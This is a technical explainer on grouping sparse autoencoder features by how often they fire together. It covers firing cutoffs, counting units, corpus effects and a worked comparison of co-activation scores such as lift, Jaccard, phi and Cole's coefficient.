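# Grouping Sparse Autoencoder Features That Fire Together: Co-activation, Shared Tokens and Subclusters

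## Sparse autoencoder features and why they fire together

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal activations of a larger network from a few active units, chosen from thousands or millions. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, call these units features. They train SAEs because many features respond to something a person can name, such as a city, a bug in a piece of code, or text in Arabic script. Some pairs of features fire on the same text far more often than they would by chance, and others far less often. Researchers use this co-activation to group features and to work out what the groups represent.

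### From a token to a few firing features

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, a vector $x$ called the token's activation. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the activation space and letting the directions overlap a little.

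An SAE is an attempt to undo this overlap, and it has two steps. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned weight vector, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU a function that turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then adds the pieces back up:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the thing that feature contributes to the rebuilt activation when it fires. Most researchers scale it to length 1. The training loss, in the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, is

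$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\| \,\right]$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, whose weight $\lambda$ the researcher chooses. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$, with no change in the output.

In a toy example with two dimensions and three features, the decoder directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the encoder weights equal them, every offset is −0.5, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is zero. The activation (3, 2) gives feature values of 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so only the first two features fire. The reconstruction is (2.5, 1.5), the squared error is 0.5, and the penalty is 0.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$.

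Newer designs keep this structure but enforce sparsity differently. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest feature values on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, as described in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026).

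A feature fires on an input when its activation exceeds a chosen cutoff. The obvious cutoff is zero, but Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used 1.5 for features in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, to reduce noise. The firing rate $p(i)$ is the share of counted inputs on which feature $i$ fires. L0 is the average number of features that fire per token, which equals the sum of the per-token firing rates. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and in all three L0 was below 300. In the smallest SAE, the average feature therefore fired on less than 0.03% of tokens.

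One feature in a small SAE often becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE trained on the same activations, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) in an SAE with 512 features, three in an SAE with 4,096, and many more in an SAE with 16,384. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, another mostly on digits, and the last on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A "San Francisco" feature in Templeton and colleagues' smallest SAE split into two in the middle-sized one and eleven in the largest.

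### Sparse does not mean independent

In their primer in *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue for sparsity on the grounds that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any one sentence or image contains few. The sparsity penalty keeps the number of active features small but does very little to determine which features are active.

The reason is visible in the loss. The penalty is a sum in which each term involves one feature, and no term involves a pair. Take two features that each fire on 1% of tokens with strength 2. Their average penalty is $0.04\lambda$ whether they always fire on the same tokens or never do. (A TopK rule does create a weak link between features, since a place that one feature takes is a place another cannot have. That makes features in general slightly less likely to fire together.)

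The penalty does affect co-activation indirectly when two concepts always appear together. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1. Separate features for the two concepts incur a penalty of $2\lambda$ per token. A single feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda$, about $1.41\lambda$, so the merged feature gives a lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, notes that without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective reliably separates concepts that always co-occur. We would therefore expect most pairs that co-fire in a trained SAE to fire separately some of the time.

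### How much co-firing chance alone produces

Two unrelated features will still coincide now and then. If they are independent, the expected number of co-firings over $N$ inputs is

$$E[n_{ij}] = N \times p(i) \times p(j)$$

Suppose one feature fires on 1% of 1,000,000 tokens and another fires on 0.5%. If they fired independently, they would fire together on about 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 50 tokens. An actual count of 1,000 would be 20 times the expected number, and a count of 3 would be far below it.

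The baseline matters most at the two ends of the frequency range. A feature that fires on 90% of tokens will co-fire with the 1% feature about 9,000 times in this sample by chance alone. Two features that each fire on 0.03% of tokens have an expected count of 0.09, so a single coincidence is an elevenfold excess, but it is too little evidence for grouping them.

Clarke and colleagues compared this baseline with observed counts in GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2-2b and found that the real distribution was broader on both sides. Many pairs fired together less often than expected by chance, and a smaller number fired together more often. The excess shrank as the SAEs grew wider.

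### Where the excess comes from

The most ordinary reason features fire together is that concepts from the same subject appear together in text. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and found that separate features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers were active. Such features will fire together across any large sample of sports writing, at least if co-activation is counted by document, even though they represent five different concepts.

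An SAE can also spread one concept over several features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of SAE on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and looked at how they encode years. Most had some features for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade, so encoding a year takes one feature of each kind. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports more generally that each concept was spread across many features, though each feature corresponded to at most one concept. Features that share a concept do not always fire together. If they divide the concept's range between them, as features for the separate days of the week do, they will rarely fire on the same token, and their co-activation count falls below the baseline.

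Sometimes a single token accounts for all of the co-activation. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found strong co-activation caused by the special token that marks the start of a text, and they had to exclude such tokens from the count. If a sample of 1,000,000 tokens consists of 1,000 texts, and two features both fire on every start marker, those markers alone produce 1,000 co-firings, which is the entire twentyfold excess in the example above. Ordinary words can also cause co-activation. Clarke and colleagues describe features for different uses of the word "how" that fire together when the context leaves the meaning open.

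Two features can also fire together because one contains the other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call one feature the parent of another, the child, if the parent fires every time the child does. "Starts with S" and "the word *short*" should be such a pair. The child never fires without the parent, so the number of co-firings is $N \times p(\text{child})$, which exceeds the baseline by a factor of $1/p(\text{parent})$. That factor is 4 for a parent that fires on a quarter of inputs and 100 for one that fires on 1%. A very high score can therefore arise simply because one feature is a special case of the other, so it isn't enough to show that the two work together.

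The autoencoder's errors also distort co-activation counts in both directions. In absorption, a term from Chanin and colleagues, the parent feature doesn't fire on the inputs where the child fires. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes hedging, in which an SAE with too few features mixes correlated concepts together.

These causes overlap, and the count $n_{ij}$ does not show which of them produced it. Bhalla and colleagues mainly distinguish structural co-activation, where features jointly represent one thing, from co-occurrence that only reflects which concepts appear together in the data, and raw counts include both.

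### Firing together and pointing the same way

A second way to measure how alike two features are is to compare their decoder directions, usually by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. This requires only the SAE's weights, not any text, and it often identifies related features. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar meanings have small angles between their vectors. The nearest neighbours of Templeton and colleagues' "Golden Gate Bridge" feature included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with Lake Tahoe and Yosemite further away.

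Two features can fire together even when their directions are not similar. Imagine a concept whose values lie on a circle, and two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). The point halfway between them on the circle is 0.71 of one plus 0.71 of the other. Both features fire at every point between them on the circle, yet their cosine similarity is zero. Features can also have similar directions without firing together. When a feature splits, the resulting features tend to have similar directions, but each may fire on different tokens. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues found a feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". Since no token begins with both, the two features should not fire on the same token.

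Bhalla and colleagues compared decoder similarity with measures computed from activations. They took nine features, three each for colours, days of the week and temperature, and checked which measures would sort them back into those three families. Two measures based on records of when features fire did so most clearly. One was the conditional probability that one feature fires given that another does, and the other was the couplings of an Ising model, a statistical model that discounts indirect links. Decoder similarity failed to recover the families, and so did the plain correlation of activation strengths, so not every measure computed from activations works. With only nine features, this is also a very small test.

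### Why researchers look at groups

One reason to group features is that a large SAE has too many to inspect one at a time, and groups give a researcher fewer things to look at. The SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 has 16 million features, which form more than a hundred trillion pairs. Even the 4,096-feature SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has about 8.4 million pairs.

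Some features also make little sense alone. In a hypothetical example from Templeton and colleagues, an SAE with no feature for New York City could still specify it by firing "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. Someone who inspected either feature alone would not find the city. Bhalla and colleagues go further and argue that when several features cover one continuous concept, only the whole group carries the geometric meaning.

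SAEs have lost some standing since their first successes. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting a concept specified in advance or at steering a model towards one. They argue that SAEs remain useful for finding concepts that nobody specified, which is also the aim of a search for groups. How far the group is the right unit remains open. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports clustering experiments on natural text as what it calls preliminary evidence that the set of firing features is meaningful to analyse. However, in the same paper's controlled edits to the meaning of a text, the set of firing features did not change in step with what a human reader would call a change in concept.

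## Recording which features fire, and on what text

Every method of grouping features by co-activation starts from a table of ones and zeros. Each row stands for one unit of counting, such as a token or a document, and each column for one feature. The entry $B_{ti}$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires on unit $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. To fill in the table, a researcher must choose a corpus, a firing cutoff and a unit of counting, and most researchers also drop features that fire too rarely or too often. These choices can determine whether two features appear closely linked or unrelated, though papers tend to mention them only briefly.

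### From text to pair counts

The text "Lima is in Peru. Oslo is in Norway. Add the salt slowly. Stir the soup again." has 20 tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one. For three hypothetical features, one firing on city names, one on country names and one on place names of any kind, the table has 20 rows and three columns. The city column has ones at "Lima" and "Oslo", the country column at "Peru" and "Norway", and the place-name column at all four.

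The number of tokens on which features $i$ and $j$ both fire is $n_{ij} = \sum_t B_{ti}B_{tj}$. Multiplying the transposed table by the table itself gives all these counts at once:

$$C = B^\top B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal of $C$ holds the number of times each feature fires. The city and country features never fire on the same token, while the place-name feature fires whenever either of them does. Common scores such as the phi coefficient and Jaccard similarity need only $C$ and the number of rows.

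### Where to put the firing cutoff

Clarke and colleagues' cutoff of 1.5 is specific to the activation scale of one family of SAEs and means little for others. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image. They rescaled every activation to length 1 before encoding it, so hardly any feature would pass a cutoff of 1.5. Instead, they counted a feature as firing whenever its value was above zero. Their SAE keeps only the 24 largest of its 384 feature values on each scene, which already removes most weak activations.

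A relative cutoff transfers more easily from one SAE to another. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets one cutoff per SAE, at the median of all its positive activations. This discards at least half of the firings and can entirely remove a feature that always fires weakly. Setting a separate cutoff for each feature avoids losing weak features this way. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a method for finding the kinds of text on which two language models perform differently, keeps the words that activate a feature in the top 75% or above a quarter of that feature's maximum.

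BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest feature values across a whole batch of tokens, so whether a feature fires on one token depends on which other tokens are in the batch. Reshuffling the corpus therefore changes the table slightly. To avoid this, Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used 5 million tokens to fit a separate cutoff for each feature with an equal-error-rate procedure. Such a procedure generally chooses the cutoff at which false alarms and misses are equally common. With these cutoffs, whether a feature fired on a token did not depend on the rest of the batch.

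Too low a cutoff fills the table with noise, and too high a cutoff removes real co-firing. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a feature for "some of" and another for "all of" that fire together, in varying proportions, on phrases like "many of". A high cutoff would remove the weaker feature, and with it the evidence that the two work together. Repeating the count at two or three cutoffs is an easy way to check how much the results depend on the choice.

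### Token, block, document or scene

Cutting the same 20-token text into four blocks of five tokens makes each sentence a block. The city and country features never fire on the same token, but both fire in the first two blocks and nowhere else. All nine entries of $C$ become 2, so the counts no longer distinguish cities from countries or from place names in general.

The two features also fire together less often than chance when counted per token, but more often than chance when counted per block. Per token, each feature fires at a rate of 0.1, so the expected number of co-firings is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2, and the observed number is 0. Per block, each fires at a rate of 0.5, so the expected number is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, and the observed number is 2.

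Whether to count per token or per block of text depends on what the researcher is looking for. Clarke and colleagues counted per token because they wanted to know whether features combine to describe a single token. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) wanted features that fire together in the same document "rather than just at the same token", so they counted per block of 256 tokens. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each of 50,000 documents in the Pile, a large public text collection. Without such a limit, a few very long documents could supply most of the counts.

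In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) recorded whether each of about 65,000 features fired on each sample of the corpus used to train the SAE. They were studying post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text, and wanted to merge narrow features into groups that correspond to whole behaviours. The driving study recorded features per scene because its model yields a single activation vector per scene at the layer under study.

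| Study | Counts as firing | Unit | Sample | What co-firing picks up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | above 1.5 (GPT-2 Small) | token | 2.048 million tokens | features that respond to the same token |
| Li and colleagues | above 1 | 256-token block | at most 200,000 blocks | features for the same subject or kind of text |
| Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues | fired or not | sample | the SAE's training corpus | features for the same topic or behaviour |
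| Gagvani and colleagues | above 0 | driving scene | 106,360 scenes | features for the same driving situation |

Firing rates are higher when measured over longer units of text. If a feature fired independently on 1% of tokens, it would fire at least once in 92% of 256-token blocks, since $1 - 0.99^{256} \approx 0.92$. If it fired on 0.1% of tokens, it would fire in 23% of blocks. Real firings cluster together, so the true block rates are lower, but a feature that fires on a moderate share of tokens can still fire in nearly every document.

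Differences in document length also make unrelated features correlate. Suppose half the documents are short and half are long, and two unrelated features each fire on 10% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. Each feature fires on 30% of documents overall, so if they were independent across all documents, both would fire on 9%. In fact both fire on 13%, the average of 1% of short documents and 25% of long ones. The excess comes entirely from length, and splitting the text into blocks of equal length removes most of it.

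A single stray firing in a long text can also be a problem. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, represent a document by each feature's highest activation on any token, so a feature can mark the whole document by firing on one token. When Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues compared pairs of model responses, they counted a feature as present only if it fired on more than 1% of a response's tokens.

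### Counting 16,000 features and a million

For 16,384 features, $C$ has about 268 million entries and takes 1.1 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. For a million features, it has a trillion entries and takes 4 terabytes, or 2 terabytes if the program stores only half of the symmetric table.

Computing $C$ directly means multiplying every entry, including the zeros. For 16,384 features over 2.048 million tokens, this takes about $5.5 \times 10^{14}$ multiply-and-add steps, or roughly a minute on a processor that sustains ten trillion per second. For a million features, it takes about $2 \times 10^{18}$ steps, or more than two days.

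Nearly all of that work is multiplying zeros. A sparse method visits only the $L0 \times (L0-1)/2$ pairs of features that fire together on each token. Li and colleagues used an SAE with an L0 of 41, which gives 820 pairs per token and about 1.7 billion updates over the same 2.048 million tokens. With a million features and an L0 of 100, there are 4,950 pairs per token and about 10 billion updates, which take a few minutes at 50 million per second. The running time depends on L0 and hardly at all on the width of the SAE. The sparse method also needs less memory, because at most 10 billion pairs can have a non-zero count, and storing two feature numbers and a count for each takes up to about 120 gigabytes.

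Counting by block reduces this advantage. If 2,000 different features fire in a 256-token block, the block contributes 2 million pairs, nearly ten times as many as counting token by token would give at an L0 of 41. More of the table's entries also become nonzero, so sparse storage saves less.

The program can process the corpus in batches and add up the results without storing all the activations. Clarke and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens, or 500 batches for their sample. The running totals should be stored as integers, because low-precision formats lose counts without warning. In half precision, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048.

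### When one coincidence looks like a fiftyfold excess

An SAE with a million features and an L0 of 100 has an average firing rate of 0.0001, and this causes trouble even when the computation is cheap. Take two unrelated features with that rate in a sample of 2.048 million tokens. Each fires on about 205 tokens, and the expected number of co-firings is

$$2{,}048{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.02$$

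A single shared token is therefore about 50 times the expected number. A given pair shares a token by chance only about 2% of the time, but 10,000 such features form about 50 million pairs. Around a million of those pairs will share at least one token by chance, each with an excess of about fiftyfold or more. Requiring three shared tokens leaves about 70 chance pairs, and requiring four leaves fewer than one. These figures are too low because they assume that tokens are independent. A paragraph of boilerplate that appears four times in the corpus can account for all four shared tokens.

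Small expected counts also make it hard to detect pairs that fire together less often than expected by chance. If the expected count is 0.02, observing no co-firings is almost no evidence that the features tend to fire separately. The expected count has to be about three before a zero becomes unusual, with a probability of roughly one in twenty, and in this sample that requires both features to fire at a rate of about 0.0012 or more. Because the expected count depends on the product of the two rates, a pair whose features are both ten times rarer needs a hundred times as many tokens.

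Levinson collected far less data per feature pair on a larger model than on a smaller one. For a GPT-2 large SAE with 20,480 features and an L0 of 64, the count covered 35 million tokens and about 209 million pairs, so the average pair fired together about 340 times. For a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 65,536 features and an L0 of 100, the count covered only 5 million tokens, and the average pair fired together about 12 times. Frequent features account for most of these co-firings, so a typical pair has fewer. Levinson calls the Gemma scan underpowered and treats its results as only directional.

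### Dropping the rarest and the most frequent features

The usual remedy is to filter features by firing rate before counting pairs. Gagvani and colleagues kept features that fire on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes. They argue that features below the lower bound fire too rarely for a reliable correlation estimate. Two unrelated features that each fire on 0.5% of the 106,360 scenes should still coincide on about 2.7 of them, so every remaining pair is at least near the point where co-activation above or below chance becomes visible. A feature above the upper bound gives little information about any particular scene. Bhalla and colleagues, in their work on concept manifolds, similarly object that features that fire everywhere dominate raw co-activation counts and carry no specific information.

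These bounds don't carry over to other SAEs. In the driving model, the average feature fires on 6% of scenes (24 of 384). *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark on language models, dropped features that fire on more than 2% or fewer than 0.001% of tokens. For Gemma, it classed anything above 0.5% as high density, so a lower bound of 0.5% per token would delete every feature it counts as low or medium density. A minimum number of firings is easier to justify than a minimum rate, because sampling error depends on counts. In a second pipeline, which grouped features by their activity on prompts and responses, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues required at least 200 examples per feature.

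Filters remove many features. Of the 384 features in the driving SAE, 125 fell below the lower bound and one above the upper, leaving 258. The dataset was built around unusual situations such as construction sites, so a feature specific to one rare hazard would probably be removed. The losses are larger in wide language-model SAEs. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) kept only features that had at least 15 activating texts in 2 million tokens and that still fired on at least 90% of their example texts after those texts were shortened. These requirements excluded 51% of the features in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million. The paper acknowledges that the filtering may favour simpler features.

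The increase with width is no accident. The team behind *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, found that firing rates shift downwards in wider SAEs, because the number of features that fire per token stays at 50 while more features share those places. Feature splitting has the same effect, since each narrower feature inherits only part of the original's firings. A researcher who widens the SAE to get finer concepts and keeps the same minimum count may filter out the very features the extra width produced. (The filter does make the arithmetic easier. If 210,000 of a million features remain, the full table shrinks from 4 terabytes to about 180 gigabytes.)

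### How the corpus and the selection of features create correlations

A co-activation count depends on the corpus as well as the features. Jiang and colleagues searched a sample of 5,000 texts from the Pile for pairs of features that co-occur in documents although their labels have little in common. Features for question-and-answer text co-occurred with features for software, and features for biography with features for category labels. Reading the texts showed that the first link came from StackExchange, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and the second from Wikipedia articles that end with a list of categories. A corpus without these two sources might not show either link.

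Jiang and colleagues mixed artificial documents, such as Croatian text full of emojis, into a sample of the Pile. In a corpus of 10,000 texts, 50 such documents were enough to produce pairs of matching features with very high co-occurrence scores. This was a success for them because they were studying datasets, but the same pairs would mislead someone who wants to learn how a model organises its concepts.

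Narrow prompt sets can make unrelated features look correlated. Suppose 50 prompts are French recipes and another 50 are English news reports. A feature for French and a feature for cooking then fire on the same 50 prompts, so their correlation is 1. In a broad collection where 2% of texts are French, 3% are recipes and the two properties are unrelated, the correlation is zero. A researcher couldn't discover this from the narrow set, because it contains no French news or English recipes. A broad corpus is the safer default. With a sample of the SAE's own training data, which Clarke and colleagues used, features also fire about as often as they did in training.

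Selecting features on the same prompts used to compute the correlations is worse, because the selection partly determines the result. For example, a researcher might take ten prompts about a topic and ten control prompts, and keep the features that fire on at least nine of the topic prompts and at most one of the controls. Any two features that pass must fire together on at least eight of the topic prompts, so their phi coefficient over the 20 prompts is at least 0.6, whatever they represent. One might respond to the topic and the other to question phrasing that all ten topic prompts share. A heat map of the selected features will show a solid block of high correlations, which may disappear on fresh text.

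The solution is to select on one set of texts and count on another, or at least to select by a quantity that does not already determine the result. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues took the second approach with a dataset in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected response, to find which features go with the preferred response in which kinds of example. They grouped the examples by the features active in either response, and only then tested for differences between the two responses. If they had grouped the examples by those differences, the test would have returned the grouping criterion. They had also formed their groups of features beforehand, on the SAE's training corpus.

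They then split the examples into odd and even rows and kept only effects with the same sign in both halves, because examples that share topics, templates or sources can overstate the evidence. The same check works for pair counts, but splitting by source is stricter. If neighbouring rows come from the same source, the odd and even halves contain the same templates, and a correlation caused by a template will pass.

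## Measures of how strongly two features co-activate

For any two features, the table of ones and zeros reduces to four counts: the number of inputs on which both fire, only the first fires, only the second fires, and neither fires. A co-activation score combines these counts into one number. Researchers have proposed about 80 such scores over more than a century (Mainali, Slud and colleagues, 2022, *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*). The few used in work on SAEs can give the same pair of features scores as different as 0.09, 0.90 and 90.

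### One pair of features, eight scores

Suppose feature A fires on 10,000 of $N$ = 1,000,000 tokens, feature B fires on 1,000, and both fire on 900.

| | B fires | B does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | $m_{11}$ = 900 | $m_{10}$ = 9,100 | $n_A$ = 10,000 |
| A does not fire | $m_{01}$ = 100 | $m_{00}$ = 989,900 | 990,000 |
| Total | $n_B$ = 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The firing rate of A is $p = 0.01$ and that of B is $q = 0.001$. If the two were independent, they would fire together on $Npq = 10$ tokens. Lift is the observed count divided by this expected count:

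$$\text{lift} = \frac{m_{11}}{Npq} = \frac{900}{10} = 90$$

Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information (PMI), and here it is about 6.5 in base 2. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of two models of gene activity in single cells, uses PMI to score pairs of SAE features over about 4 million positions. If two features never fire together, their PMI is minus infinity, so a program that computes PMI needs a rule for such pairs.

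Four other scores are simple fractions of the counts:

$$\text{simple matching} = \frac{m_{11}+m_{00}}{N} = 0.99 \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{m_{11}}{\min(n_A, n_B)} = 0.90$$

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2m_{11}}{n_A+n_B} = \frac{1{,}800}{11{,}000} \approx 0.16 \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{m_{11}}{m_{11}+m_{10}+m_{01}} = \frac{900}{10{,}100} \approx 0.09$$

The phi coefficient is

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}} = \frac{890{,}000{,}000}{3{,}144{,}850{,}000} \approx 0.28$$

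Phi is the Pearson correlation of two columns of ones and zeros, and *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation methods, includes a short proof. It also notes that phi is undefined if either feature never or always fires, because the denominator is then zero.

Mutual information measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about the other. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues divided it by the square root of the product of the two features' entropies:

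$$\text{NMI} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{H_A H_B}} \sum_{\text{cells}} \frac{m}{N} \log\frac{m}{E}$$

The sum runs over the four cells of the two-by-two table. In each cell, $m$ is the observed count and $E$ is the count expected if the features were independent. The entropy $H_A = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$ measures the uncertainty about whether A fires. With natural logarithms, the four terms of the sum are 0.00405 (both fire), −0.00085 (only A), −0.00023 (only B) and 0.00089 (neither), which add up to 0.00386. The entropies are 0.0560 and 0.0079, so the normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0.18. Some software divides by the average of the two entropies instead, which gives 0.12. NMI values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same divisor.

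The next table shows how the scores change if the same two features share only the 10 tokens expected by chance, or if B fires only where A does.

| Score | 10 shared tokens (chance) | 900 shared tokens | 1,000 shared tokens (B only where A fires) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 | 90 | 100 |
| PMI (base 2) | 0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Simple matching | 0.9890 | 0.9908 | 0.9910 |
| Overlap | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1 |
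| Dice | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Jaccard | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| NMI | 0 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

### Why the scores disagree

Simple matching is the share of tokens on which two features are both active or both silent. Sparse features score high because both are silent on most tokens. With these rates, two unrelated features score 0.989 and the highest possible score is 0.991, so simple matching is a poor choice for per-token records.

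The overlap coefficient is the share of the rarer feature's firings on which the more frequent feature also fires. This makes it the right measure for finding a narrow feature inside a broader one. However, a feature that fires on 90% of tokens has an overlap of about 0.90 with every unrelated feature that fires less often. A and B have the same overlap, but their lift is 90, while the lift of an unrelated pair is 1. Overlap should therefore be reported with lift or another comparison with chance.

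Jaccard and Dice measure how close the two features come to firing on the same set of tokens. A and B score low because A fires on 9,100 tokens without B. The two scores always rank pairs in the same order, since Dice equals $2J/(1+J)$, where $J$ is the Jaccard similarity. The choice between them matters only when setting a cutoff or when a clustering method uses the values as weights.

Neither score corrects for chance, so both can be high for unrelated features that fire often, as features do when counted per block. Suppose two features each fire in 80% of blocks. If they were independent, they would fire together in 64% of blocks, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.64/0.96, or about 0.67. A Jaccard of 0.6 therefore means they fire together slightly less often than by chance. For two features that each fire on 1% of tokens, the same 0.6 means they fire together on 0.75% of tokens, 75 times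 the chance rate.

Mainali and colleagues found this problem in published ecological research. An analysis based on Jaccard had concluded that plant communities were more stable on more isolated islands, contrary to the prevailing theory. When they reanalysed the same records with an index based on the odds ratio, the result reversed and agreed with the theory. The odds ratio is $m_{11}m_{00}/(m_{10}m_{01})$, and its logarithm is zero for independent records whatever their rates. For A and B the odds ratio is 979 and its natural logarithm is 6.9.

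Lift measures how far co-activation exceeds chance, but it can be at most $1/p$, where $p$ is the rate of the more frequent feature. Two features that fire on exactly the same 30% of blocks have a lift of only 3.3, while A and B have a lift of 90 despite far less agreement. Ranking by lift therefore puts rare pairs at the top, and these pairs have the least data behind them.

The phi coefficient corrects for chance and reaches 1 only if two features fire on exactly the same inputs. It suits a search for near-duplicate features or features that belong to one tightly linked unit, though it doesn't suit every kind of pair. In Li and colleagues' comparison of five measures, the clusters based on phi agreed best with decoder directions.

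### The ceiling on phi and Jaccard

In terms of rates, with $r$ the share of tokens on which both features fire, phi is

$$\phi = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

If $p$ is larger than $q$, the two features can't fire together more often than B fires at all, so $r$ is at most $q$. Substituting $r = q$ turns the numerator into $q(1-p)$, and the fraction simplifies to

$$\phi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}}$$

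For A and B, this is $\sqrt{0.00099/0.00999} \approx 0.31$, so phi could not exceed 0.31 even if B fired only where A does. A threshold of 0.35 would therefore discard even a perfect parent–child pair with these firing rates, and reducing noise or adding data would not change that.

When both rates are small, the ceiling is close to $\sqrt{q/p}$. A parent that fires four times as often as its child caps phi at about 0.5, and one that fires a hundred times as often caps it at about 0.1. To pass a cutoff of 0.35, a perfect child must fire at least about one-eighth as often as its parent. Jaccard has a lower ceiling. If B fires only where A does, the features share $Nq$ tokens and at least one of them fires on $Np$ tokens, so

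$$J_{\max} = \frac{q}{p}$$

The Jaccard similarity is 0.10 for A and B, and 0.01 for a parent and child when the parent fires a hundred times as often as the child. A cutoff of 0.5 excludes every pair in which one feature fires more than twice as often as the other.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, argue on these grounds that phi is not a proper measure of dependence. Their example is an outbreak of smallpox in Leicester in 1892–93, in which 197 of 199 vaccinated patients recovered, but only 139 of 158 unvaccinated ones. Vaccination seems strongly linked to recovery, yet phi is 0.23. They conclude that phi measures how close two events are to being the same event, and recommend two other scores for dependence. Cole's coefficient, for pairs that fire together more often than by chance, is

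$$C = \frac{r - pq}{\min(p,q) - pq}$$

This equals phi divided by its ceiling, and for A and B it is 0.90. Yule's $Q$ uses the same products of counts as phi's numerator:

$$Q = \frac{m_{11}m_{00}-m_{10}m_{01}}{m_{11}m_{00}+m_{10}m_{01}}$$

For A and B it is 0.998. Both scores reach 1 when one feature fires only where the other does. In the smallpox data, Cole's coefficient is 0.83 and $Q$ is 0.86.

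$Q$ and Cole's coefficient can still differ widely for sparse features. If A and B shared 30 tokens instead of 900, they would still co-activate three times as often as expected by chance, and $Q$ would be 0.51 but Cole's coefficient only 0.02. For rare features, $Q$ mostly follows lift, while Cole's coefficient is the overlap coefficient corrected for chance. Cole's coefficient is therefore better for finding child features that fire within a parent's tokens, because it is low when, as in this example, the supposed child fires outside the parent 97% of the time.

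Dividing phi by its ceiling also has a drawback. A broad feature for place names would score close to 1 with features for cities, rivers and countries, even if no two of those three ever fire on the same token. Plain phi is better for merging duplicates, because it is low between a parent feature and a much rarer child, which are not duplicates.

### Negative correlation

Two features that fire together less often than by chance have a negative phi, but for sparse features the value is always close to zero. The lowest possible phi comes from $r = 0$. As long as $p + q$ is at most 1, this gives

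$$\phi_{\min} = -\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}$$

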